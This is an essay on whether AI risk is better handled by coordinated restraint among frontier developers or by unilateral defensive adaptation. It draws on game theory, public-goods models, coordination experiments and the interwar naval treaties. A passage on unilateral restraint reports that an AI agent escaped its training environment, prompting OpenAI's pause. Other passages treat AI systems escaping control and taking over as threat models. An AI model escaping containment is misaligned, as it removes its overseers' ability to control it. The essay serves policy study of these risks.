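# Collective Restraint and Unilateral Adaptation as Routes to Stability in AI Development

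## The two routes and the argument that separates them

The dangers of rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) range from AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons to AI systems that escape their operators' control. There are two broad ways to prevent disaster. The main developers can agree to limit what they build or how fast they build it. Alternatively, companies, governments and the operators of hospitals, power grids and laboratories can strengthen their defences against whatever the developers produce. A common view in AI policy is that limits need many parties to commit together, while one party can start building defences alone. If that is right, defence is the easier place to begin, but it doesn't follow that defence is enough.

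### The actors

Only a few companies and state projects, usually called frontier developers, can train the most capable AI models. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin puts the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI at the top. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek compete with them. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every economically relevant field.

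The American and Chinese governments can make a limit binding, which no company can do to its rival. American companies may need their government's help even to agree among themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult. His essay set off the September 2026 calls for "pacing", which means developing frontier AI below the fastest possible speed without halting it.

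The defending side includes far more actors, most of whom will never train a frontier model. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, counts state and local governments, startups, established companies and individuals among those with useful work to do.

### Restraint, adaptation and stability

In a restraint regime, the main developers or states all limit the AI they build or how fast they build it. The most concrete recent candidate, still a proposal, comes from OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), in which company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI labs would agree on shared thresholds and would need proof of adequate safeguards to move past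 each one. The thresholds could loosen as safety methods improved. The suggested measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes an earlier version from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in which each lab would commit not to cross a common limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a set milestone. Neither version is a working regime. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be set, who would check compliance, or what would happen after a defection, in which a party breaks, evades or leaves a limit that others are keeping.

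Adaptation covers measures that reduce the harm done by AI of a given capability and spread, without limiting its development. A company that expects AI-written phishing emails can train its staff to recognise them and let only a few employees open its most sensitive files. The emails still arrive, and the model that writes them is as good as before, but fewer of them succeed. This definition follows *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which borrows the distinction between mitigation and adaptation from climate policy, where mitigation cuts emissions and adaptation prepares for the warming that happens regardless.

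Controls on who may use a finished model don't fit neatly into either route. Bernardi and colleagues group them with limits on development, because both change what AI is available and to whom. Toner, by contrast, values short delays in release because they give defenders time to prepare.

Both routes are meant to produce stability, a state in which no major actor gains by abandoning its present course and in which accidents or attacks do not escalate to catastrophe. A situation can meet one of these conditions and fail the other, as an economic model of AI competition shows. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a development speed between zero and one, while safety advances at a fixed speed between those limits. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

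If that risk is low enough, neither firm gains by slowing down, and both race indefinitely. Their lead over safety keeps growing, so disaster eventually comes. The race sustains itself but is not stable in the full sense. If the risk is high, the firms can settle into advancing exactly as fast as safety does. The risk in the model is then zero and neither firm gains by sprinting ahead, so this outcome meets both conditions.

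### Four options, of which the usual contrast covers two

What a measure does and how many parties it takes are separate questions. Crossing them gives four options.

| | One party acting alone | Several parties acting together |
|---|---|---|
| Limit development | Unilateral restraint: one developer pauses the training of its most capable models while its rivals carry on | Restraint regime: all frontier developers stop at a shared limit until they can show adequate safeguards |
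| Reduce exposure | Individual adaptation: a hospital trains its staff against phishing and restricts access to patient records | Collective defence: all companies that make synthetic DNA screen their orders, so that a buyer whom one refuses cannot go to another |

People who contrast restraint with adaptation usually compare the top right of this table, a treaty-like agreement among rivals, with the bottom left, a hospital improving its own security. These options differ in both respects, so if the agreement is harder to arrange than the hospital's training course, the reason might be that limits are harder than defences or that acting together is harder than acting alone. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) considers the number of necessary contributors separately, since some problems depend mainly on one actor's effort while others require many actors to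 contribute.

Unilateral restraint means that one company or country limits its own AI development without a matching promise from others. It needs nobody else's consent, and it does happen. According to Constantin, OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where the company was training it, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". It is uncertain how much such a step improves safety, and for how long.

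Collective defence is protective work that succeeds only if several parties do it together, and it can be as demanding as a treaty. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan favour defence over restrictions on AI companies. But they concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* that building resilience requires action and investment from a much wider set of actors than keeping dangerous models from spreading does. They suspect this is one reason governments have neglected resilience.

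### Two games that look alike

Analysts can use game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, to study when promises of restraint will hold. They look for a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

In a simple model, two developers, A and B, can each restrain themselves or race. If both restrain themselves, each scores 4. If both race, each scores 2. A developer that restrains itself while the other races scores 0. These numbers are invented, and their order matters more than their size. The type of game depends on the remaining score, for a developer that races while the other restrains itself. If that score is 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing.

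| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A 4, B 4 | A 0, B 5 |
| A races | A 5, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

If developer B restrains, developer A scores 4 by restraining and 5 by racing. If B races, A scores 0 by restraining and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so both race and score 2 when they could have scored 4. Trust does not help, because a developer that is certain its rival will restrain still scores more by racing. The payoffs have to change, and a penalty of slightly more than one point for racing alone would be enough to remove that advantage.

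If the score for racing alone drops from 5 to 3 and the other scores stay the same, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the others will. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave and catch a hare.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
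| A restrains | A 4, B 4 | A 0, B 3 |
| A races | A 3, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

Joint restraint and joint racing are now both equilibria. A developer that abandons joint restraint drops from 4 to 3, and one that stops racing alone drops from 2 to 0. Which equilibrium the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will restrain itself. Restraint then gives A an average payoff of 4*p*, and racing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. The two are equal when *p* is two thirds, which is A's break-even confidence in B's compliance. Above it, A does better to restrain. The prisoner's dilemma has no break-even point because racing there gives 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* even when A is certain that B will restrain itself.

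Whether the true number is nearer 5 or 3 depends on how much a developer gains by winning and how much of the resulting danger falls on the winner too. Roussel and colleagues build a two-state model around these quantities, in which a state that races accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and an uncontrolled superintelligence harms winner and loser alike. If each state fears its rival's lead more than the catastrophe, a race is the only stable outcome, a situation they call "Preemption" that includes the prisoner's dilemma. When the perceived cost of catastrophe is higher, the model can produce a "Trust" situation with the structure of a stag hunt, and when it is higher still, both states pause without needing any assurance. In a lopsided case, "Subversion", the leading state pauses and the trailing state takes the opportunity to race.

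Fudenberg and Koh find a similar ordering for firms. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When the risk is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and when it is high, only pacing is.

People who discuss AI races tend to use the prisoner's dilemma, sometimes where the stag hunt fits better. Martin writes that the leading American companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. But if that assurance would persuade them to slow down, they are in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company assured that its rival would slow down would still race, because racing would then be safer.

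*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) observes that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, which makes the stag hunt the easier problem. The paper adds that repetition can move players from a prisoner's dilemma towards a stag hunt. If they expect to meet again, the prospect of retaliation makes cheating today less attractive, and the prospect of continued cooperation makes cooperating more attractive.

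In both tables, developers do better by restraining together than by racing together, 4 against 2. The ranking is reversed in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where two players who both choose unsafe development earn 2 each per round and two who both choose safe development earn only 1. Theorists call this a deadlock because, leaving aside the danger, the players have no joint interest in restraint. The danger in that experiment grows as a player keeps making unsafe choices. If its maximum is above about 13 percent, both players do better over the whole race by choosing safety together, though the unsafe choice still earns more in every round. A restraint regime therefore depends first on the parties believing in the danger, and only then on their trusting each other.

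### The argument

The case for thinking that restraint needs more coordination than adaptation has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The safety gained by restraint depends on every capable developer. If one of them carries on, the dangerous model can still arrive. Fudenberg and Koh build this into their model, where the risk depends only on whichever firm is ahead.
2. Restraint costs a party ground against rivals who do not share it. In both games the developer that restrains alone scores 0. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, makes the same point about countries, warning that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".
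3. Violations are hard to see and can pay quickly. A company can train a model and use it internally before outsiders learn what it can do, and by then it may have a lead that its rivals cannot close in time.
4. Much defensive work repays whoever does it, whatever others do. A hospital that repairs its software is harder to break into even if the hospital across town repairs nothing.
5. Adaptation therefore needs less coordination than restraint.

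The premises about restraint reinforce one another. Safety depends on every capable developer, so a party that limits itself may gain little safety by doing so. It also falls behind in the meantime, which gives it reason to wait until the others move. Cheating is hard to detect, so it has reason to worry even after everyone has promised restraint. Defence avoids these problems to the extent that premise 4 is true. Where protective work returns more than a party puts into it, whatever others do, doing the work is the better choice. Racing is also the better choice whatever others do in the prisoner's dilemma, which is why all parties there end up worse off than if they had all shown restraint.

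Toner comes close to stating this conclusion. She writes that managing the misuse of AI does not all come down to "a massive feat of international coordination", because so many different actors can do something useful separately. She is arguing against a policy of keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely, so applying her point to limits on development extends it beyond what she argues.

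The conclusion is modest. "Less coordination" still allows for defensive work that needs a great deal of it, and premise 4 covers only "much" defensive work, which may not include the part that matters most. A measure that is easier to coordinate is also not necessarily sufficient. Defences that anyone can begin tomorrow may fail against the worst dangers, and stopping those may require an agreement that takes years to reach. Toner herself is not optimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years of each other. She also excludes the risk of AI systems taking over from her argument, because people have long experience of adapting to powerful tools in bad hands but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

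## Why restraint depends on the least restrained developer

If nine of the ten most capable AI developers stop at an agreed limit and the tenth carries on, the world might get nine tenths of the safety that full agreement would have brought, or almost none of it. The argument that restraint needs more coordination than adaptation assumes that almost all of the safety would be lost. That is true for some dangers from AI but not for others, because separate efforts can combine into a shared benefit in different ways.

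### Sums, weakest links and best shots

In economics, a public good is a benefit that reaches everyone, including people who did nothing to provide it. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes three rules for how much of it a group gets. Under the sum rule, the amount is the total of everyone's contributions. Under the weakest-link rule, it is the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule, the largest.

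His example of a weakest link is a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds the dike along his own shore. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods the whole island, so any extra height on a neighbour's dike is wasted. Brooks retells the example in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*.

The economist Scott Barrett applied the same rules to countries in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cuts in greenhouse gases follow the sum rule, since a tonne avoided counts the same in any country. The polio vaccines were a best-shot case, in which an American charity paid for the research and the whole world uses the result. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link task because every country must eliminate it.

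Restraint need not be a weakest-link good. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* covers mutual restraint and weakest links in separate chapters. His example in the 2006 chapter is the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which follows the sum rule, so a country that kept using them would have done some damage without cancelling everyone else's cuts.

Weakest-link goods are also easier to provide than one might expect. An islander can't free-ride by skimping on his dike, because his neighbours' dikes won't protect him. Hirshleifer concluded that groups fall short of the ideal amount least under the weakest-link rule, more under the sum rule, and most under the best-shot rule, where everyone can wait for somebody else. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this ordering in the laboratory and found strong support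 for it.

AI restraint lacks this advantage, because a developer that abandons restraint while others maintain it gains more than the effort it saves. In Barrett's analysis of disease eradication, eradication is only a coordination problem if a country gains by eliminating the disease once every other country has done so, and a prisoner's dilemma if it doesn't. The last country with smallpox had a strong reason to eliminate it, because everyone could then stop vaccinating. The last unrestrained AI developer would have the frontier to itself, which is a strong reason to continue.

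Brooks has a different objection to the island story, which is that an islander who distrusts his neighbour can build a dike around his own plot. If two people each own half of a square island, a dike around one half is 50% longer than the owner's stretch of coast, but it protects him whatever the neighbour does. A weakest link therefore constrains people only where protecting themselves separately would be too burdensome, and adaptation raises the question of whether it would be.

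### Which rule fits which danger

The weakest-link rule fits best where a single model could cause the catastrophe. If an AI system that escaped its operators' control could do worldwide harm, the danger would depend on the most capable system anyone builds, and it would make little difference how many others had held back. Barnett (2026) applies the same reasoning to states in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, arguing that restraint has to be global because a catastrophically dangerous system threatens everyone, whichever country it comes from. Global restraint still only has to include those able to build such a system, which a university laboratory with a few dozen chips cannot yet do.

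Misuse depends only partly on the least restrained developer. An attacker needs only one capable model, so a single developer that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can undo the caution of the rest. But the harm also depends on how many people can get a capable model and how easily, and each additional careful developer reduces that access somewhat.

The total risk of contained accidents is closer to the sum of the developers' individual risks. If each of ten developers independently runs a 1 percent risk per year of an accident that is serious but does not spread, the chance of at least one such accident is about 9.6 percent a year. If five of them stop the risky work, that chance falls by about half, to 4.9 percent.

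Safety research can be a best-shot good. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to monitor AI systems and publishes it, all the others can use it. Under a scheme like OpenAI's, in which developers may pass a limit once they have adequate safeguards, that discovery could shorten the period of restraint for everybody.

So the premise holds for catastrophes that one model could set off, but much less well for harms that accumulate. The dangers people most often cite to justify a restraint regime are mainly of the first kind.

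### How much trust each extra party requires

In the two-developer stag hunt, a developer needs two-thirds confidence that its rival will comply. If there are more developers with the same scores, and one defector is enough to spoil the outcome for those who restrain themselves, a developer needs two-thirds confidence that all the others will comply. With *n* developers, if each of the others complies independently with probability *p*, the chance that they all comply is *p*ⁿ⁻¹, and restraint breaks even when this equals 2/3.

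| Developers | Trust needed in each of the others | Chance that all the others comply if each is 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 90% |
| 3 | 82% | 81% |
| 5 | 90% | 66% |
| 10 | 96% | 39% |

Nine rivals who are each 90 percent reliable sound like good partners, yet the odds are against all nine keeping their word.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that developers decide independently. If one inspection system or one frightening incident pushes them all toward the same choice, the chance that all of them comply can be nearly as high as the chance that any given one does. In the extreme case, where either all comply or none do, 67 percent trust is enough for ten developers, just as it is for two. That is a reason to base a regime on shared inspections rather than ten separate promises. Dependence between developers' choices can also make full compliance less likely. If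 the reward for racing alone grows as rivals drop out, each developer that complies gives the next one more reason to race.

The calculation also assumes that every party is equally likely to comply. If one party has only a 50 percent chance of complying, the chance that everyone complies can't exceed 50 percent, however reliable the rest are. One badly distrusted party can therefore lower that chance more than several slightly doubtful ones.

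The scores might also be wrong. If a developer that restrains itself while another races scores 1 instead of 0, the confidence it needs that all the others will restrain themselves falls from two thirds to one half. With nine others, that means about 93 percent confidence in each. Repeated dealings and the threat of punishment can change the scores too.

### What people do when the lowest effort counts

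The classic experiment on this problem is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose an effort level from 1 to 7, without talking to one another, and then learned the lowest choice in their group. As Crawford (1991) explains in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, each student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort.

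If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and nobody could gain by switching. If everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. If the only options were 7 and 1, a student would expect to earn the same from either when there was a 50 percent chance that all the others would choose 7. With 15 others deciding independently, each would have to be about 95 percent likely to choose 7.

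In the large groups, first choices varied widely and then fell quickly, and within ten rounds 72 percent of the students had reached the lowest effort. The experimenters then removed the cost of effort, so that choosing the highest level, 7, carried no risk. In the first round 84 percent chose 7, and by the fifth 96 percent did. When the experimenters restored the cost, cooperation collapsed again, with 84 percent at the lowest effort within five rounds. For AI, this suggests that a record of cooperation when restraint is easy is a poor guide to what developers will do when it becomes risky. Reducing what a developer loses if it alone shows restraint may help more than building such a record.

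Pairs did much better than larger groups. Most pairs reached the highest effort when the same two students stayed together, but pairs reshuffled after every round were less consistent, so group size does not fully explain the results. Crawford suggests that only students in fixed pairs chose their effort partly to influence their partner's next choice. Two governments that make an agreement and expect to deal with each other for decades are more like a fixed pair than a group of 15 silent strangers.

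### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Unlike the students, AI developers can talk to one another. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) studied players who could negotiate and found that their success depended on whether they knew the threshold for catastrophe.

In the experiment, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten cheap chips at 10 cents each and ten expensive ones at €1 each, and every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, every player lost a large sum. Before contributing, each player proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

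| What players knew | Groups | Average contribution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150 chips, loss of €15 | 10 | 151 chips | 8 avoided catastrophe |
| Threshold of 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 10 | 156 chips | 10 avoided it |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss of €15 | 10 | 77 chips | None avoided it |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss between €10 and €20 | 10 | 80 chips | None avoided it |

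The payments explain the difference. With a known threshold of 150, the natural share is 15 chips each, ten cheap and five expensive. If everyone else contributes 15, a player who holds back the five expensive chips saves about €5 but loses €15, so the threat of catastrophe gives each player a reason to contribute. When the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, one more expensive chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by at most one percentage point. The chip costs €1, but that reduction is worth only 15 cents to the player who buys it, or 20 cents with the ordinary return. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten players together. Each player therefore gains by leaving the expensive chips to the others, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

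Talking did not solve this problem. Groups facing an unknown threshold proposed higher targets than the other groups, about 166 chips on average, but contributed less than half of that. When the threshold was known, 98 percent of players contributed at least what they had pledged. Each of the two failures in those groups came from one person who contributed far less than promised. Even though success depended on the group's total, one defector was enough to make a group fail when it had aimed only slightly above the threshold.

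A little uncertainty about the threshold causes most of the harm to cooperation. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups could handle uncertainty up to a certain size but not beyond it. With the payments above, an expensive chip is worth its price to the buyer only if the possible thresholds span less than about 16 chips. In the experiment, 40 percent of groups avoided catastrophe when the range was 145 to 155, and none did when it was 140 to 160.

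In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether a warning halfway through could help a group reach a shared target. Groups of six people had ten rounds to build up a fund. Some groups knew that they needed $120, and others knew only that the figure lay between $0 and $240. With a threshold of $120, 90 percent of the informed groups would have succeeded, compared with 30 percent of the uninformed. The success rate rose to 40 percent when a warning in the sixth round narrowed the range to $84–$156, and to 70 percent when the warning narrowed it to $108–$132, though with only ten groups per condition this second gain could be chance. Only a fifth of the groups given the narrower range raised the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, although it would have cost each player just $22 out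 of $40.

AI developers are in the position of the uninformed groups. Barnett argues that nobody can tell in advance what a model will be able to do, or how capable it must be to produce dangerous successors without human help, so governments may learn where the threshold was only after crossing it. Capability evaluations could provide early warnings, but he doubts that current tests measure risk precisely enough to set a clear red line.

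In the experiments, the known threshold worked because crossing it even slightly made a loss certain. Negotiators can choose a definite limit, such as a test score or an amount of computing power, but slightly exceeding that limit doesn't set off a catastrophe, so the parties have to impose a penalty themselves.

The results with an uncertain loss are more encouraging, since they suggest that developers need not agree on how bad a disaster would be. But the players all knew that the loss would be at least €10, which was enough to make prevention worthwhile, so the results don't show how a developer that thinks the danger is imaginary would act. In *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, Barrett (2012) found in theory that when the net benefit of avoiding catastrophe is lower, treaties typically sustain only modest cuts, even if everyone knows the threshold.

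### What happens when developers race

A developer that races must still decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and picks a safety level between zero and one. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, disaster strikes everyone. The model also includes "enmity", which is how much a team minds a rival's success. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

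When enmity is at its maximum, capabilities are spread evenly between zero and one, and the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up. If it were any more careful, the runner-up could win by being less careful. The runner-up therefore determines how safe the winning system is, even though it doesn't build one. The average lead shrinks as teams join, so the winner's average safety falls from 33 percent with two teams to 17 percent with five and 9 percent with ten.

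More information about capability makes teams less safe. If no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, the safety level in the same example is 50 percent with two teams, 20 percent with five and 10 percent with ten. A team that doesn't know how it compares with the others has less reason to cut corners on safety, since that may not change who wins.

This is in tension with Barnett's recommendation that the United States and China exchange information about their internal AI capabilities. He expects the exchange to lay a foundation for later inspections and to show each side whether its rival is nearing a dangerous threshold. It might, but in the Armstrong model the same information also shows a leader how much it must cut back on care to stay ahead. At least until a limit is in place, information about how close behind a rival is would be riskier to exchange than information about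 whether it is keeping to a limit.

The model has a single finish line and one winner, and safety always slows developers down. If those assumptions change, a race need not create a dilemma. Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues showed this in *To Regulate or Not* (2020), where developers copy whichever strategy earns more. Unsafe developers work faster but may lose everything in a setback. Suppose they are one and a half times as fast, and the race is short enough for the final prize to outweigh everything earned along the way.

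- If the risk of a setback is below about 33 percent, developers as a group earn more by being unsafe, and unsafe behaviour spreads.
- Between about 33 and 78 percent, they would all earn more by being safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway.
- Above about 78 percent, safe behaviour spreads without any regulation.

Only the middle range is a dilemma. In long races, Han and colleagues even found conditions under which encouraging more risk-taking would improve the total payoff. But that total includes only the developers' payoffs. If most of the harm falls on people outside the industry, a race that is efficient for developers can still be bad for everyone else.

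### Who has to be inside, and why the number may grow

For now, only a few parties are essential. Barnett thinks a regime could start with an agreement between the United States and China, which would each bring in their allies. States would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that would make the limit easier to evade. This is conceivable because a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres.

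Several trends could lengthen the list. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability, and Barnett cites estimates of the reduction that range from threefold to sixtyfold per year. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, a developer could train its equivalent on about 3,700 chips after three years at the slow rate, or on about 28 after two years at the fast rate. Methods for splitting a training run across many small clusters would also let a developer keep each cluster below the size at which monitoring begins. Legal sales and smuggling are also spreading chips to more countries, and if fewer states align with the United States or China, a deal between the two will bind fewer of the others.

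The number of parties whose restraint matters would grow most abruptly if the weights of a dangerous model leaked. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few, so restraint would then depend on everyone with a small cluster and a copy, rather than on a handful of developers. Deleting the original wouldn't solve the problem, because no one can yet prove to a rival state that no copies remain. Barnett therefore wants governments to prevent such models from being trained at all, and to set up the means to do so early.

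His proposal doesn't strictly require every state to join. He allows that diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might contain a few that refuse. But if the chips outside the regime are enough for a dangerous training run, the risk remains, even if they make up only a small share of the world's total.

### The smallest coalition worth joining

The economist Thomas Schelling generalized this qualification in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). He considered a prisoner's dilemma with many players and defined *k* as the number who must cooperate before the cooperators are better off than if nobody had cooperated. If *k* equals the total number of players, an agreement is worth signing only if it includes everybody. If *k* is smaller, a partial coalition can benefit its members, though the outsiders benefit more.

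Suppose there are ten developers, and each one that restrains itself gives up 4 points but provides 1 point of safety to each of the ten, itself included. A developer that restrains itself alone loses 3 points, and four that do so together break even. If five do so, each gains 1 point and each of the five outsiders gains 5. If all ten do so, each gains 6. Five is the smallest group whose members gain, so *k* is five. The members will resent the outsiders but have no reason to wait for them to join. If the safety arrives only when all ten restrain themselves, as the weakest-link rule implies, *k* is ten.

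Schelling added that the number outside a coalition can matter more than the number inside. If enough ships hunt whales without limit, no group of whalers, however large, can make itself better off by holding back. Barnett has the same kind of worry about untracked chips.

Schelling's players are all alike, but AI developers differ widely in how close they are to building a dangerous model. If a single model could cause a catastrophe, *k* may be as high as the number of developers who could soon build that model, but the coalition doesn't need every AI company in the world. If the strongest outsider is three years behind the agreed limit, a coalition of the leaders can hold at that limit for up to three years before the outsider passes it. The members gain if they value what they can do in that time, such as developing better safeguards or persuading the outsider to join, more than the progress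 they gave up. If the outsider were only three months behind, the same agreement would be worth little.

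## What counts as a comparable constraint, and why timing matters

A coalition of leading AI developers has to agree on what each member gives up. Developers that restrain themselves fall behind rivals that don't, which is part of the reason to expect trouble. Shared restraint can also make a developer fall behind, because the same limit may set one developer back a year and another not at all. Negotiators therefore look for comparable constraints, which are limits that each party judges will set it back about as much as its rivals.

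### Why equal limits have unequal effects

Suppose developer A's best model scores 100 on some agreed measure of capability, developer B's scores 90, and both gain 10 points a year. If they freeze development today, A stays 10 points ahead for as long as the freeze lasts. If they agree on a ceiling of 110 instead, A reaches it in a year and then waits while B catches up. Each rule applies the same terms to both developers, but only the freeze preserves A's lead.

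They could also fix a ratio, with B always allowed 90 percent of whatever A has. This changes the present balance least, but it makes B's inferiority a term of the agreement, which B's domestic critics can point to every year.

A cap on a single input favours developers that have more of the others. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic calculations a chip performs) to train, and many took far less. The figure comes from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's data. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per model would not have affected most of those models, but it would have stopped any rival that needed more than that to get the same result.

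### The cost of going first

Even a fair limit hurts whoever adopts it before their rivals do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. A government that paused six months before its rival agreed to do the same could therefore lose its whole lead.

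Treaty drafters have several ways of dealing with this, such as making everyone's obligations begin on the same day. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 bound nobody until all five signatories had ratified it, which took until August 1923.

Treaties can also require a minimum membership before they take effect. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer needed eleven ratifiers that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of those chemicals. A high minimum protects early joiners, but it can also let individual states block the treaty. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states and has still not entered into force.

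The parties can also move in matched steps. The START treaty of 1991 required Washington and Moscow each to cut their missiles and bombers to 2,100 within three years, 1,900 within five and 1,600 within seven, so neither could get far ahead of the other in disarming.

These devices work less well when the technology moves quickly. The Washington treaty took effect eighteen months after it was signed. An AI developer with that much notice of a freeze would have a strong reason to train the largest model it could before the freeze began.

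### The naval treaties, 1922 to 1938

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning more battleships than they could comfortably afford. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that they scrap 66 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers): 30 American, 19 British and 17 Japanese. The ships, some in service and some half built, totalled almost 1.9 million tons. He based the cuts on each navy's existing strength, counting unfinished ships, so that each would roughly keep its rank.

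The three countries signed a treaty in February 1922, together with France and Italy. With a few exceptions, they agreed to start no new capital ships for ten years, to keep later ones under 35,000 tons, and to work towards these totals:

| | Capital ships, tons | Aircraft carriers, tons | Capital ships as a share of the American total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
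| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |

Japan had asked for 70 percent of American tonnage. Its planners believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack had to be about 50 percent stronger than the defender. The American fleet would be 43 percent stronger than Japan's if Japan had 70 percent, and 67 percent stronger if Japan had 60 percent. The Japanese navy therefore believed that those ten points determined whether its fleet could defend the country.

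American codebreakers had read the telegrams in which Tokyo told its delegates that they could settle for 60 percent, so Hughes held out for that figure. In return for accepting it, Japan got a ban on new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including Guam and the Philippines. It also kept the battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had counted as unfinished and the Japanese insisted was complete. To compensate, America finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones.

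The treaty capped the size of cruisers, the next largest warships, at 10,000 tons and their guns at 8 inches, but it did not cap their number. Navies started building cruisers up to both limits, and by 1930 Japan had finished or begun twelve. At a conference in Geneva in 1927, Britain and America accepted in principle that parity should extend to cruisers, but they failed to agree on what it meant. Britain wanted 70, many of them small, to patrol its trade routes. America had fewer overseas bases and wanted fewer, larger ships that could sail farther.

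America, Britain and Japan reached a compromise in London in 1930. America could have 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12, while Britain got more tonnage in light cruisers. Japan got about 60 percent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 percent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. As a further concession, America agreed to delay its last three heavy cruisers, beginning them no earlier than 1933, 1934 and 1935. This kept Japan above 70 percent in that class until the treaty was due to expire at the end of 1936.

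Since France and Italy had not accepted the new limits, the London treaty included an escalator clause. If a country outside the limits built enough ships to threaten a member's security, that member could exceed its own quota, and the other members could then do so in proportion.

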